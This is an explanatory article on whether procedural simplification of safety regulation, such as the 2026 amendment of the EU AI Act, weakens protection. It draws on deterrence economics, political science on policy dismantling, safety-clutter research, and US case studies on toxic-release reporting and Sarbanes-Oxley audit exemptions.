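# Procedural simplification and the weakening of AI safety obligations

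## What is procedural simplification, and what does an AI safety duty consist of?

Procedural simplification is a change to the paperwork, timing, checking or enforcement of a legal duty that leaves the duty itself in place. Governments use it to make regulation cheaper without reconsidering its purpose. It has long been used in fields such as finance, railways and medicines, and is now being applied to artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, which had been in force for less than two years. An "omnibus" is one act that amends several laws at once. Supporters of such changes expect the same safety for less money, while critics suspect that simplifying the procedures also removes some of the safety.

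A law might require a company to test its CV-sorting software for errors before selling it, and to write a report of what it tested and found. Removing the test requirement would be a substantive amendment, because the company could then sell untested software without breaking the law. Removing only the report requirement would be procedural simplification. A company that skipped the test would still break the law, but an inspector would have no report to ask for and would have to find out some other way.

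### The parts of a duty

Any safety duty has six parts: who it applies to, what they must do, what proof they must keep, when the duty applies, who checks, and what happens after a breach. The table below shows these parts for CV-sorting software, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among the "high-risk" uses of AI.

| Part of the duty | CV-sorting software under the AI Act | A change to this part alone |
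|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market; the deployer, which uses it professionally, has duties of its own | Exempt small providers |
| What they must do | Manage risks, use sound data, allow for human oversight, make the system accurate, robust and secure | Remove the human oversight requirement |
| What proof they must keep | Technical documentation and logs | Accept a shorter form |
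| When it applies | From 2 August 2026 in the original law | Move the date back |
| Who checks | The provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | Inspect less often |
| What follows a breach | Penalties under national rules | Lower the fines, or warn first |

Procedural simplification changes how compliance with a duty is proved, when it is due, how it is checked and what happens if the duty is breached. Changing who has the duty or what they must do is a substantive amendment.

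### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material and applies from December 2026.

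High-risk systems come next and carry the most duties. Besides recruitment tools, they include software that scores exams or creditworthiness, safety components in transport networks, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the amendment, repeats an earlier estimate that no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications fall into this class. It puts the theoretical maximum cost of compliance at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the provider either does the assessment itself or pays an outside organisation, called a "notified body", to do it.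 Systems at the two lower levels carry transparency duties or hardly any duties.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. When a company builds an AI agent on somebody else's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately and may hold a different company responsible for each (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or designated as such by the European Commission.

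Supervision is also split. The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, so national authorities oversee most AI systems, as they do toys or machinery. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the Office also oversee the AI systems of very large online platforms and search engines.

Much of the practical content of a duty is in technical standards outside the Act. The Act requires human oversight and accuracy in general terms, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing detailed specifications that engineers can follow. Nannini and colleagues list separate drafts for risk management, quality management, cybersecurity, bias and data quality, and one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards are voluntary, but a company that uses them is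 legally presumed to comply, and in certain cases it may assess its own system where it would otherwise need an outside body. The drafters missed their deadline of 31 August 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026. In a survey cited by the European Commission, of firms that had signed up to early voluntary compliance, a fifth of respondents thought their costs would be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools. Many Member States were also late in naming the authorities that were to check compliance. The timing of a duty therefore depends on whether standards bodies and national governments have finished their work.

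### Duties to manage risk

Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk providers are management-based rules, a type that regulators used for food and chemicals long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A technology-based rule targets the firm's actions, for example by requiring it to install a particular filter. A performance-based rule targets the output, for example by limiting emissions. A management-based rule targets planning. It requires the firm to work out what could go wrong in its own operations and draw up procedures to prevent it, but lets the firm choose the methods.

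American meat processing shows how this works. Under rules issued in 1996, a plant must identify the hazards at each stage of its production line. It must also find the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each point, and decide how and how often to verify that the limit holds. When a point exceeds its limit, the plant must find and correct the cause and keep the affected meat off the market. It must also keep extensive records. Federal inspectors do not approve the plant's plan in advance, but they may read it and all related records, and they may take their own samples. The rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, which regulators began to develop after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, similarly require a hazard analysis for every process, written operating procedures that the firm certifies every year, and a compliance audit every three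 years.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits cases where harm is hard to measure and firms differ a great deal. In those cases, firms know far more about their own risks than the government does, and neither performance standards nor prescribed technology works well. The government should generally set a performance standard if it can measure the harm cheaply, and it can prescribe the technology if firms are alike and their technology is stable.

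AI fits that description closely. The same Act has to cover exam scoring and surgical robots, and the technology changes from year to year. Outcomes are also hard to measure. The European Commission justifies the Act partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it difficult to tell whether a rejected job applicant was treated unfairly. The Act therefore requires providers to run a risk management process, govern the training data, keep logs and maintain a quality system. It also bans some practices outright, and its accuracy requirement is somewhat like a performance standard. But most of the high-risk chapter requires providers to manage risk and to be able to show that they have done so.

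The effect of simplification depends on the type of rule. Under a performance-based rule for a factory chimney, the government could abolish the factory's emissions report and an inspector could still measure the smoke directly. Under a management-based rule, the hazard analysis is both a document and the safety work. A meat plant, for example, uses its temperature log to learn that a cold room has failed. Because records and assessments make up much of the duty, an attempt to cut only paperwork can easily cut the duty as well.

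Not all required paperwork protects people. Coglianese and Lazer warn that unless regulators design planning rules well, firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public. Massachusetts, for example, requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans. Little is lost by no longer requiring a plan that nobody follows. Duplicate paperwork can also be cut. When the US workplace safety and environmental agencies found that their chemical accident rules overlapped, they coordinated them so that one management system would satisfy both, without reducing what firms had to do about their hazards.

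### Where the border blurs

Procedural simplification and substantive amendment overlap because keeping records is part of keeping AI systems safe, and a tighter definition would not fully separate them. Some changes are still easy to classify. For example, the European Union's amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps", the next size up, use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The form must still cover the same list of elements, and the documentation must still demonstrate that the system complies.

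The duty on AI literacy is a harder case. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The amended text requires measures "to support the development of" that understanding and adds that firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The article keeps its number and title, but a training session that taught staff nothing might have breached the old wording, and it is harder to see how it would breach the new one.

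Under another new provision, the Commission must specify, by August 2027, which requirements may be limited for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. It may limit a requirement only where the product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. This spares providers from doing the same work twice if the Commission judges the equivalence correctly, but if it is wrong, it removes a requirement that the product law does not replace. Postponement raises a different problem because it changes only the date on which a duty starts to apply, yet the duty binds nobody until then.

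Labels are therefore a poor guide to whether a change is procedural. The European Commission described its proposals for AI and other digital laws as technical adjustments that leave the framework's objectives unchanged. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a policy brief from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the same proposals substantive changes. Each description fits some of the provisions.

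### How simplification drives count success

A government that promises to cut red tape needs a number to show for it, and the usual source is the Standard Cost Model. It measures administrative burden, the cost to firms of supplying information that the law requires. *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'*, an annex of Commission guidance, gives the formula as price times quantity, summed over all the required actions. Price is an hourly rate multiplied by the hours that the task takes. Quantity is the number of firms multiplied by how often each must do it. For a single task:

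*yearly cost = hourly wage × hours × number of firms × times per year*

Torriti explains in *Standard cost model* that the wage includes overheads and normally comes from official statistics, so the result is an estimate from averages rather than a sum of actual bills. The model also separates burdens from "business as usual" costs, which are the costs of information that firms would gather even if no law required it.

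Suppose that 2,000 companies must each write a test report for their CV-sorting software once a year, that the report takes 20 hours, and that an hour costs €40. The yearly cost is €40 × 20 hours × 2,000 companies, or €1.6 million. Abolishing the requirement would save the full amount, and requiring the report every second year would save an average of €800,000 a year. If half the companies would write the report anyway for their own purposes, the burden of the yearly requirement is only €800,000.

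Suppose that one report in a hundred reveals a fault that the company then repairs before sale. That keeps 20 faulty products a year from reaching job applicants. Abolishing the report would still save €1.6 million, the same as if the reports had never caught anything, because the formula has no term for harm prevented. The formula also leaves out some costs. For example, the UK government's *Technical Annex* to its estimate of administrative burdens counts the hours that businesses spend on forms but excludes second-order effects, such as any chilling effect of the burden on what businesses do.

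The original AI Act required providers to register a system in an EU database if it was used in a high-risk field but they concluded that it was exempt from the high-risk rules because it did only a narrow or procedural task. The Commission proposed dropping this registration and, as the Jacques Delors Centre reports, put the saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies 1,485 companies. The centre objected that the estimate left out what authorities and the public would lose, a list of the systems whose providers had exempted themselves. It also pointed out that under the Commission's own guidance, officials should assess benefits alongside cost savings. The model allows officials to do this but does not include benefits in its own calculation.

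A calculated saving can also come with better protection. The European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, to replace separate reports to several authorities, and assumed that it would halve the €440 cost of a report. At the current 1,340 reports a year, the saving is 0.5 × 1,340 × €440, or €294,800. If firms reported all 188,800 incidents that the Commission estimates occur each year, the saving would be about €41.5 million. The proposal is partly based on the argument that complicated procedures are one reason firms report so few incidents. If that is right, simpler reporting would give the authorities more information, a benefit that the formula leaves out along with the harms.

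The EU uses this kind of arithmetic in its targets, which aim to cut burdens by 25% for all firms and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. In 2023 the target covered only reporting costs. The European Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025) widened it to all recurring administrative costs, which the EU's statistical office had put at roughly €150 billion for 2022. A 25% cut would therefore save €37.5 billion a year by the end of the Commission's term in 2029. The Commission also promised to look for savings in other compliance costs, but set no figure. So of the two changes to the CV-sorting law, dropping the report counts fully towards the target, while most of the cost of the test falls outside it.

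The European Commission set the targets on the condition that cuts should not undermine policy objectives, but it did not quantify that condition. It says it had reached more than €22 billion in net annual savings by the end of July 2026, and it credits the digital package, which includes the AI amendment, with €1.2 billion a year. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026), however, describes the €22 billion as potential savings from measures the Commission has proposed, several of which are still before the Parliament and the Council.

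## How can a duty protect less when its wording stays the same?

A safety duty protects people only when firms carry it out. Firms do so partly because they fear a penalty, and that fear depends on proof, checks and sanctions, the parts of a duty that procedural simplification changes. Economists usually trace the standard model of this incentive to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

### The firm's calculation

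A firm that weighs only cost complies when

*c ≤ p × F*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the probability that a breach leads to the penalty. For that to happen, the authority must detect the breach, decide to act on it, and impose a sanction that survives any appeal. So

*p = chance of detection × chance of action × chance that the sanction sticks*

In an example with invented figures, the company that sells CV-sorting software would spend €0.8 million on testing. The authority would detect an untested product half the time and act on 40% of the breaches it detects, and half of its sanctions would survive. That makes *p* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. With a fine of €10 million, the expected penalty is €1 million, so the company tests. If the government then abolishes the test report and the chance of detection halves, the expected penalty falls to €0.5 million.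 The company now saves €0.3 million on balance by skipping the test, even though the law still requires it and the fine is the same.

Because the three chances multiply, halving the authority's willingness to act would have had the same effect as halving detection. The government could restore the incentive by raising the fine to at least €16 million. Detection could fall from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing this company's decision, but any further fall would change it. A series of small cuts can therefore look harmless until one takes detection below 0.4. Across an industry, the effect is more gradual. If firms' compliance costs range evenly from zero to €2 million, halving the expected penalty from €1 million to €0.5 million reduces the share that comply from a half to a quarter.

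Simplification also lowers *c*, which can offset the loss. If the report accounted for €350,000 of the €800,000, the test alone costs €450,000, and the company still tests when the expected penalty is €500,000. But this offset applies only to a company that would otherwise have skipped both the test and the report. A missing report is easy to spot, so a careless company may well file one and skimp on the testing behind it. Abolishing the report doesn't make honest testing more attractive to that company, and it removes a document that might have exposed the shortcut.

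*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company of this kind, an AI vendor that chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if auditability reaches a fixed floor, such as a certification requirement. They can monitor the product afterwards, but this is worth little to them if they cannot easily change supplier. The vendor makes its product only as auditable as the floor requires, and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance" when the result falls short of what would be best for society. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights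 brings it to zero. These values illustrate the mechanism and are not real-world measurements.

The model implies that the vendor's documents still matter when switching is so costly that customers stop monitoring altogether. In that case, the vendor's reduction in harm is proportional to 1 − *e*^(−*αt*), where *t* is the auditability floor and *α* is how strongly auditability helps detection. With the example's values (*α* = 1, *t* = 0.2), this expression is about 0.18. Halving the floor cuts it to about 0.10. So even a vendor that treats documentation as a formality does less to reduce harm when the documentation requirement shrinks, because the documents could help expose it.

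The basic model leaves out reputation, civil liability and professional norms. Customers may leave a firm whose product fails, injured people may sue it, and engineers may test because they would be ashamed not to. Where these pressures are strong, a fall in the expected penalty may have very little effect. Burnat and Davidson find that liability tied to the harm itself remains effective even when detection is weak. These pressures can partly depend on official paperwork, since a claimant's lawyer may need the same logs as the inspector. The model also assumes that firms know their duties and can estimate *p*, which is doubtful for a small company facing a new law.

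### Who notices, and who can object

The deterrence model takes procedures as given, but political scientists have asked who chooses them and why. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians design administrative procedures to keep agencies under control without having to watch them. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, extends the argument by describing two ways procedures do this. They determine what information an agency has and whom it depends on for that information, and they slow the agency down so that politicians hear of a decision before it takes effect. One of the paper's examples is the burden of proof. In American law at the time, a drug's maker had to prove it safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. When the science is uncertain, who bears the burden can alone decide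 the outcome. Legislators can therefore "stack the deck" by writing procedures that suit the groups they favour.

They also explain why politicians find it hard to correct a change. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President each have a veto and each want a somewhat different policy. They agree on a compromise, but the agency carries out something else that lies between their three positions. Any move back to the compromise would make at least one of them worse off, and that one would block it. For simplification, the theory predicts that moving a burden of proof or cutting off a source of information will shift results towards whoever gains by it, and that the shift will tend to last even if the original majority dislikes it.

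The evidence that politicians can steer agencies through procedure is mixed. Legislators clearly care about procedure. In 1977, after long debate, the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record of its reasons when it made clean air rules. Balla studied a reform of how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* he found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose income than to the doctors whom the reform was meant to benefit. Woods surveyed American state administrators and found that they perceived less influence from elected politicians where rules had to pass a cost-benefit test or similar analysis. Both results count against the idea that politicians can steer agencies reliably by procedure, though neither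 suggests that procedures are neutral.

In a related theory, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols", in which politicians look for failures themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for affected people to complain. Fire alarms are less work for politicians because other people do the watching. But those people need information, and McCubbins and colleagues add that the alarm works only if the agency believes that politicians can punish it or undo its decision. On this theory, cutting public registers, notices or rights to complain can do damage out of proportion to the savings, because each one helps many people outside government to spot and report failures. The damage should be greatest where victims cannot recognise the harm unaided. For example, diners with food poisoning usually know that something went wrong, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty program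 usually doesn't.

### Change without repeal

A law can also lose force when even its procedures stay the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this "drift", meaning that a policy's effect changes while its structure does not, usually because circumstances have changed. His main example is a 1974 American law regulating workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Many companies switched to such plans, and state efforts to extend health coverage reached fewer and fewer workers. Employers could achieve this without winning a repeal, because they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy.

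Hacker distinguishes drift from three other kinds of policy change and uses two conditions to predict which will occur: how hard it is to change the law formally, and how much discretion the law leaves to those who carry it out. If formal change is hard and discretion is wide, opponents of a policy will redirect it from within, which he calls "conversion". If formal change is hard and discretion is narrow, they will block updates and let the policy drift. If formal change is easier, they will either add a competing policy on top of the old one or rewrite the old one.

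Procedural simplification often resembles conversion, since it changes how officials and firms carry out a duty that remains in law. Management-based rules should be especially open to conversion because they leave so many decisions to the firm. Drift is more likely with fixed lists and numerical thresholds, because the technology can change faster than they do. Hacker's evidence comes from social insurance in one country, and he acknowledged that there was almost no good data on how officials implement such rules. He also accepted that drift is sometimes accidental.

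*Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer et al., 2012) distinguishes four strategies for cutting a policy, based on whether politicians actually decide to cut it and whether they want the public to see the cut.

| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| **No decision to cut** | Default: leave a rule alone while conditions change around it | Symbolic: announce cuts and do not follow through |
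| **Decision to cut** | Arena shifting: hand the policy to another body or level of government, perhaps with a different budget | Active: cut openly and claim the credit |

According to this theory, politicians hide a cut when they expect blame and advertise it when they expect thanks. Procedural simplification lets a minister do some of both, publicising the savings while the effect on safety stays hidden in technical detail.

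Direct evidence for the EU comes from Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level*, which used official documents and 17 interviews to trace attempts to cut environmental law from 1992 to 2016. The attempts were open, although their backers often denied that they were deregulating, and most of them failed. In the 1990s they were largely symbolic. In 2001 the European Commission set out to reduce the number of existing policies by 25% by 2005, but missed the target. When it reviewed two nature protection laws, more than 500,000 people backed the environmental groups' campaign to defend them, and in December 2016 the Commission declared the laws fit for purpose.

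This record is a reason to doubt that a drive against red tape must end in weaker law. It is weaker evidence about quiet changes, because the study was designed to explain visible attempts. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, argue that the effect of an EU environmental law can change after its adoption through the non-legislative acts that fill in its details, which such a study would not cover. Lenschow et al. (2020) also found resistance to outright dismantling, and urged researchers to look for subtler shifts in implementing measures and enforcement.

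Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests why such places matter. He compared the politics of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. Politicians deferred to their expertise, and much of the bargaining took place in informal groups where managers were well represented. Managers had much less of an advantage on executive pay, which attracted public anger. If he is right, business will tend to win on procedural details and lose ground after a scandal. The campaign over the nature laws fits that pattern. But business wins do not always weaken safety, because firms also lobby against useless forms.

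### When less paperwork means more safety

Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018), who study safety inside organisations, offer the opposing theory in *Safety clutter*. They define clutter as procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. They describe three sources: duplication, as when workers record the same hazard on two forms; generalisation, as when office staff complete a risk assessment designed for a building site; and over-specification, as when an organisation writes pages of instructions for a simple job.

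They also explain why clutter builds up. After an accident, adding a form is easy and looks responsible. Anyone who wants to remove one must argue that it is useless and risk the blame if an accident follows. Blame therefore discourages managers from removing procedures, including bad ones, which is the opposite of the effect that theories of hidden dismantling describe. Procedures accumulate unless someone makes a deliberate effort to reduce them.

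Rae and Provan developed the point a year later in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. "Safety work" is activity meant mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. "The safety of work" is how well the organisation prevents injury. They distinguish four kinds of safety work: expressing a shared commitment to safety, demonstrating safety to outsiders such as regulators and clients, setting rules for front-line staff, and changing the physical workplace. An organisation can do a great deal of the first three without removing a single hazard. Because safety work is easier to count than accidents that did not happen, managers may come to judge safety by how much safety work is done.

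In this account, paperwork can do harm. It takes time from people who could be looking for faults, staff learn to treat safety procedures as a formality, and managers may believe they have dealt with a danger because the file is complete. The lost time is the easiest of these harms to quantify. Suppose a software company's safety team spends 400 hours a year on duplicate reports, and its testers find one serious fault for every 50 hours of testing. Moving those hours to testing would uncover eight more serious faults a year. If the company instead cut the team's time by 400 hours, it would find no additional faults, but the saving would be the same under the Standard Cost Model.

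Much of the argument about clutter rests on examples and on reasoning about how organisations behave, not on accident counts before and after clutter was removed. Studies of surgery provide some harder evidence on part of it. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries as they introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The Canadian province of Ontario then had its hospitals adopt such checklists and report publicly on their use. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of those hospitals, nearly all of which reported very high compliance. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

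The results may differ because the first hospitals changed how their teams worked, while many in Ontario mainly ticked boxes. But Ontario's death rate was also already low, and the eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement it found may have had other causes. Near-perfect paperwork in Ontario still did not bring the gains seen in the earlier study. This supports the distinction between safety work and the safety of work, but it does not show that scrapping the checklist would have made patients safer.

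The claim that simplicity raises compliance has stronger support, at least in taxation. In *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments with the Belgian tax authority, varying its letters to income taxpayers. Shorter, clearer letters made people more likely to file and pay on time. Warnings about penalties improved compliance further, but appeals to civic duty did not help. Simplification was far more cost-effective than standard enforcement.

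The letters in the Belgian experiments made the duty easier to understand without changing the tax owed or the authority's power to collect it. In the deterrence model, *c* fell and *p* did not. Rewriting an obscure form in plain language is a simplification of the same kind, but the experiments offer little support for abolishing the form, which would also remove the inspector's evidence. The warnings worked too, which suggests that clarity and deterrence can reinforce each other.

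### Telling the two accounts apart

In both theories, paperwork is distinct from protection. They differ on what a given procedure did before the government removed it, which is a factual question. The table lists observations that would help answer it.

| What to observe after a simplification | If the procedure protected people | If it was clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, compared with similar firms that the change did not affect | Rises | Stays level or falls |
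| The hours that firms save | Firms cut safety staff or give them other work | Staff spend more time on testing and repairs |
| Faults of the kind the procedure used to reveal | More of them reach the public | There were few, or other checks catch them |
| Which firms change most | Those with high compliance costs and little to fear from customers or courts | Those with the most duplicate or ill-fitting paperwork |

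The comparison with unaffected firms matters because harm may be rising or falling anyway. In this design, called "difference-in-differences", researchers subtract the change over time in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. If injuries fell by 5% at firms that no longer had to file a report, the reform might look like a success. But if they fell by 12% at similar firms that still had to file, the comparison would suggest that the reform reduced the improvement by seven percentage points.

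The number of breaches that an authority records is a poor test of how well a duty protects people, because it falls both when firms comply more and when inspectors catch a smaller share of breaches. A useful measure has to come from a source that the reform did not change, such as hospital records for workplace injuries, air monitors for pollution, or researchers' tests on a random sample of products.

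It is even harder to tell whether a simplification has made rare disasters more likely. Suppose that an industry has a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and that a simplification doubles the risk. The chance of five years without a catastrophe falls only from about 90% to about 82%, so five such years provide almost no evidence about whether the change was dangerous. Researchers need more frequent warning signs, such as near misses or faults found in late checks. Those signs usually come from records that somebody has to keep, so a simplification that abolishes the records can also remove the means of judging its effects.

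## Did protection fall when paperwork and independent checks were cut?

Whether protection falls when a government cuts paperwork or an outside check depends on which problems the old procedure caught and what else can still catch them. Three American cases give some evidence on both points. In each, the underlying duty stayed in law. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let more factories file a short form about their toxic chemicals. In 2010 Congress permanently excused small listed companies from having an auditor check their accounting controls, and regulators widened that exemption in 2020. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed the employees who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf.

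### The short form for toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster and a series of leaks at a related plant in West Virginia. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report every year how much of it they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limits on emissions, so its effect depends on readers such as residents and researchers, and on officials who enforce other laws. Ohio, for example, has compared the reports with factories' pollution permits to decide where to inspect.

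For each chemical, a factory normally files a report called Form R, which lists how much it released to air, water and land and how much it recycled or treated. If the amounts are small, the factory may instead file Form A, on which it names the chemical and certifies that the total is below a ceiling. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) raised the ceiling.

| Type of chemical | When a factory could use the short form before | When it could do so from the 2006 reports onwards |
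|---|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals | At most 500 pounds a year in total, counting everything released, recycled, burned for energy or treated | At most 5,000 pounds in total, of which at most 2,000 pounds released |
| Toxic chemicals that persist and build up in the body, such as lead and mercury | Never | Nothing released, and at most 500 pounds recycled, burned for energy or treated |
| Dioxins | Never | Never |

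The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that about 22,200 detailed reports, 28% of the total, could become short forms. About 6,620 facilities could switch at least one report, and 3,565 of them could switch all their reports and so publish no quantities. One of these, a petroleum terminal in Los Angeles County, released 13 chemicals to the air, including benzene, which is highly toxic. It could use the short form for all 13 because it released less than 2,000 pounds of each. Residents of 64 counties could lose the details of every release.

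The EPA had calculated that the same change would remove only 0.14% of the pounds released nationwide from the detailed reports. Both figures can be right, because a few giant sites dominate the national total. The EPA's 0.14% came to 5.7 million pounds, while each of the four largest mines reported at least 56 million pounds in 2006, about ten times as much. The national percentage is therefore of little use to people who live next to the petroleum terminal.

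The savings were small too. The EPA put them at about $6 million a year, or 3% of the hours industry spent on the inventory. Divided among the 6,620 facilities, that is roughly $900 each. The calculation used the same logic as the Standard Cost Model. GAO thought $6 million was too high, because the White House budget office had insisted on older, larger estimates of how long the forms took. A newer engineering study implied savings about a quarter lower. Facilities still had to work out their quantities to see whether they qualified for the short form, so the rule could spare them only part of the work.

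The EPA had ways to reduce companies' paperwork that lost less information. Its free reporting software had already saved companies about twice as much as the new rule would, without removing any data, and a 2005 revision had deleted redundant boxes from the forms. EPA staff broadly accepted the change for persistent chemicals, since it applied only where nothing had been released. They had dropped a proposed higher ceiling for other chemicals because the inventory would lose too much information. According to GAO, senior managers revived it at the budget office's urging, to meet a promise to cut burdens by the end of 2006. The budget office disputed GAO's account of its role.

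Far fewer companies used the short form than the rule allowed. EPA received 12,365 short forms for 2006, up from 10,930 for 2005 (EPA, 2008). That increase of 1,435, or 13%, compares with GAO's upper limit of 22,200 reports. The comparison is rough, because one short form can cover several chemicals, but the gap is large. GAO had expected some of this gap, because companies had used the short form for only 54% of the reports that seemed to qualify under the old ceiling. Some companies filed the detailed form anyway to show their progress in cutting pollution, and others did so because it helped them track their own materials.

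These assessments measured how much information was lost, not whether factories polluted more. The EPA argued that the rule would reduce pollution because a factory could qualify for the short form by releasing less. *EPA Streamlining TRI Data Companies provide less information* (2008), a trade-press report, records that the agency repeated this argument when use of the form rose. The rule could in principle have had that effect, but the first year's increase in use mostly reflects a change in reporting. The EPA published the final rule on 22 December 2006 and applied it to releases in that same year, so companies had only nine days to respond to the final ceilings.

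Reported releases fell by 2% between 2005 and 2006, but this doesn't show the rule's effect either, because much of the fall came from electric utilities, whose releases are far above the new ceilings. The inventory is also poorly suited to judging a change to its own reporting rules. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied Massachusetts, where a factory need not report a chemical that it uses in quantities below a threshold. She estimated that up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in toxic releases could have come from factories that stopped reporting. A study of the 2006 rule would have needed separate air or water samples.

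There was little time to carry one out, because Congress voided the rule on 11 March 2009 and the EPA restored the 500-pound limit the following month. GAO credited its own analysis for much of the decision. The reversal is an exception to McCubbins and his colleagues' prediction that procedural changes tend to last, but this change was unusually visible. The proposal had drawn more than 100,000 comments, most of them hostile, and 12 state attorneys general had opposed it.

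### The auditor's second opinion

The rules in the second case protect investors' money rather than people's health, but researchers have measured their effects more closely. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set two requirements for a listed company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess those controls every year and report whether they work. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give a signed opinion, called an attestation, on the managers' assessment.

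Companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million have never had to obtain the attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for them, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent. That exempted about 5,500 companies, 61% of those listed, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). A 2012 law exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million. Managers at all these companies must still assess their controls and report the result.

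The attestation is expensive for a small company. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost the exemption by growing too large for it. A biotechnology company told GAO that its fees would double from $500,000 to $1 million. One benefit of the exemption is that such a company can spend the money on research.

#### Estimating weaknesses that nobody reported

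The main danger is that managers report sound controls when the controls are weak. If nobody checks, this leaves no direct record, so researchers have to infer it. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) looked for exempt companies that reported effective controls although their other characteristics suggested weak ones. To use invented numbers, if 20 in every 100 companies of a certain kind are expected to have weak controls, but only 12 in every 100 exempt ones report them, about eight in 100 are probably misreporting. The method is better at estimating how many companies misreport than at identifying them, and any error in predicting weak controls carries over into the estimated cost.

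For the years 2007 to 2014, Ge and colleagues arrived at three sums:

- Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees.
- Companies that misreported their controls had $719 million less in operating performance, because they did not fix the weaknesses.
- A fall of $935 million in the market value of those companies came later than it would have if they had disclosed the weaknesses.

Subtracting the saving from the two costs leaves $1.27 billion, which is not a net loss to the economy, mainly because the $935 million measures a delay. The shares were already worth less, but their price took longer to fall. Investors who bought during the delay overpaid, and those who sold to them gained the same amount, so most of the $935 million passed from one group of shareholders to another. This harmed the buyers, and protecting them is one purpose of the law, but it did not make the economy $935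 million poorer. Adding the $935 million to the $719 million may also count some of the harm twice, since a share price falls partly because investors expect weaker performance.

Comparing only the $388 million with the $719 million makes more sense, though the two figures are still not fully comparable. The $388 million is an estimate of the fees that companies did not pay, and it leaves out the staff time they saved by not dealing with auditors. The $719 million loss is accurate only if the right companies were identified and weak controls caused their poor results. Badly run companies tend to have both weak controls and low profits, and an auditor's opinion would not have fixed all of that. The loss would still exceed the saving unless the true loss were at least about 46% lower than the estimate.

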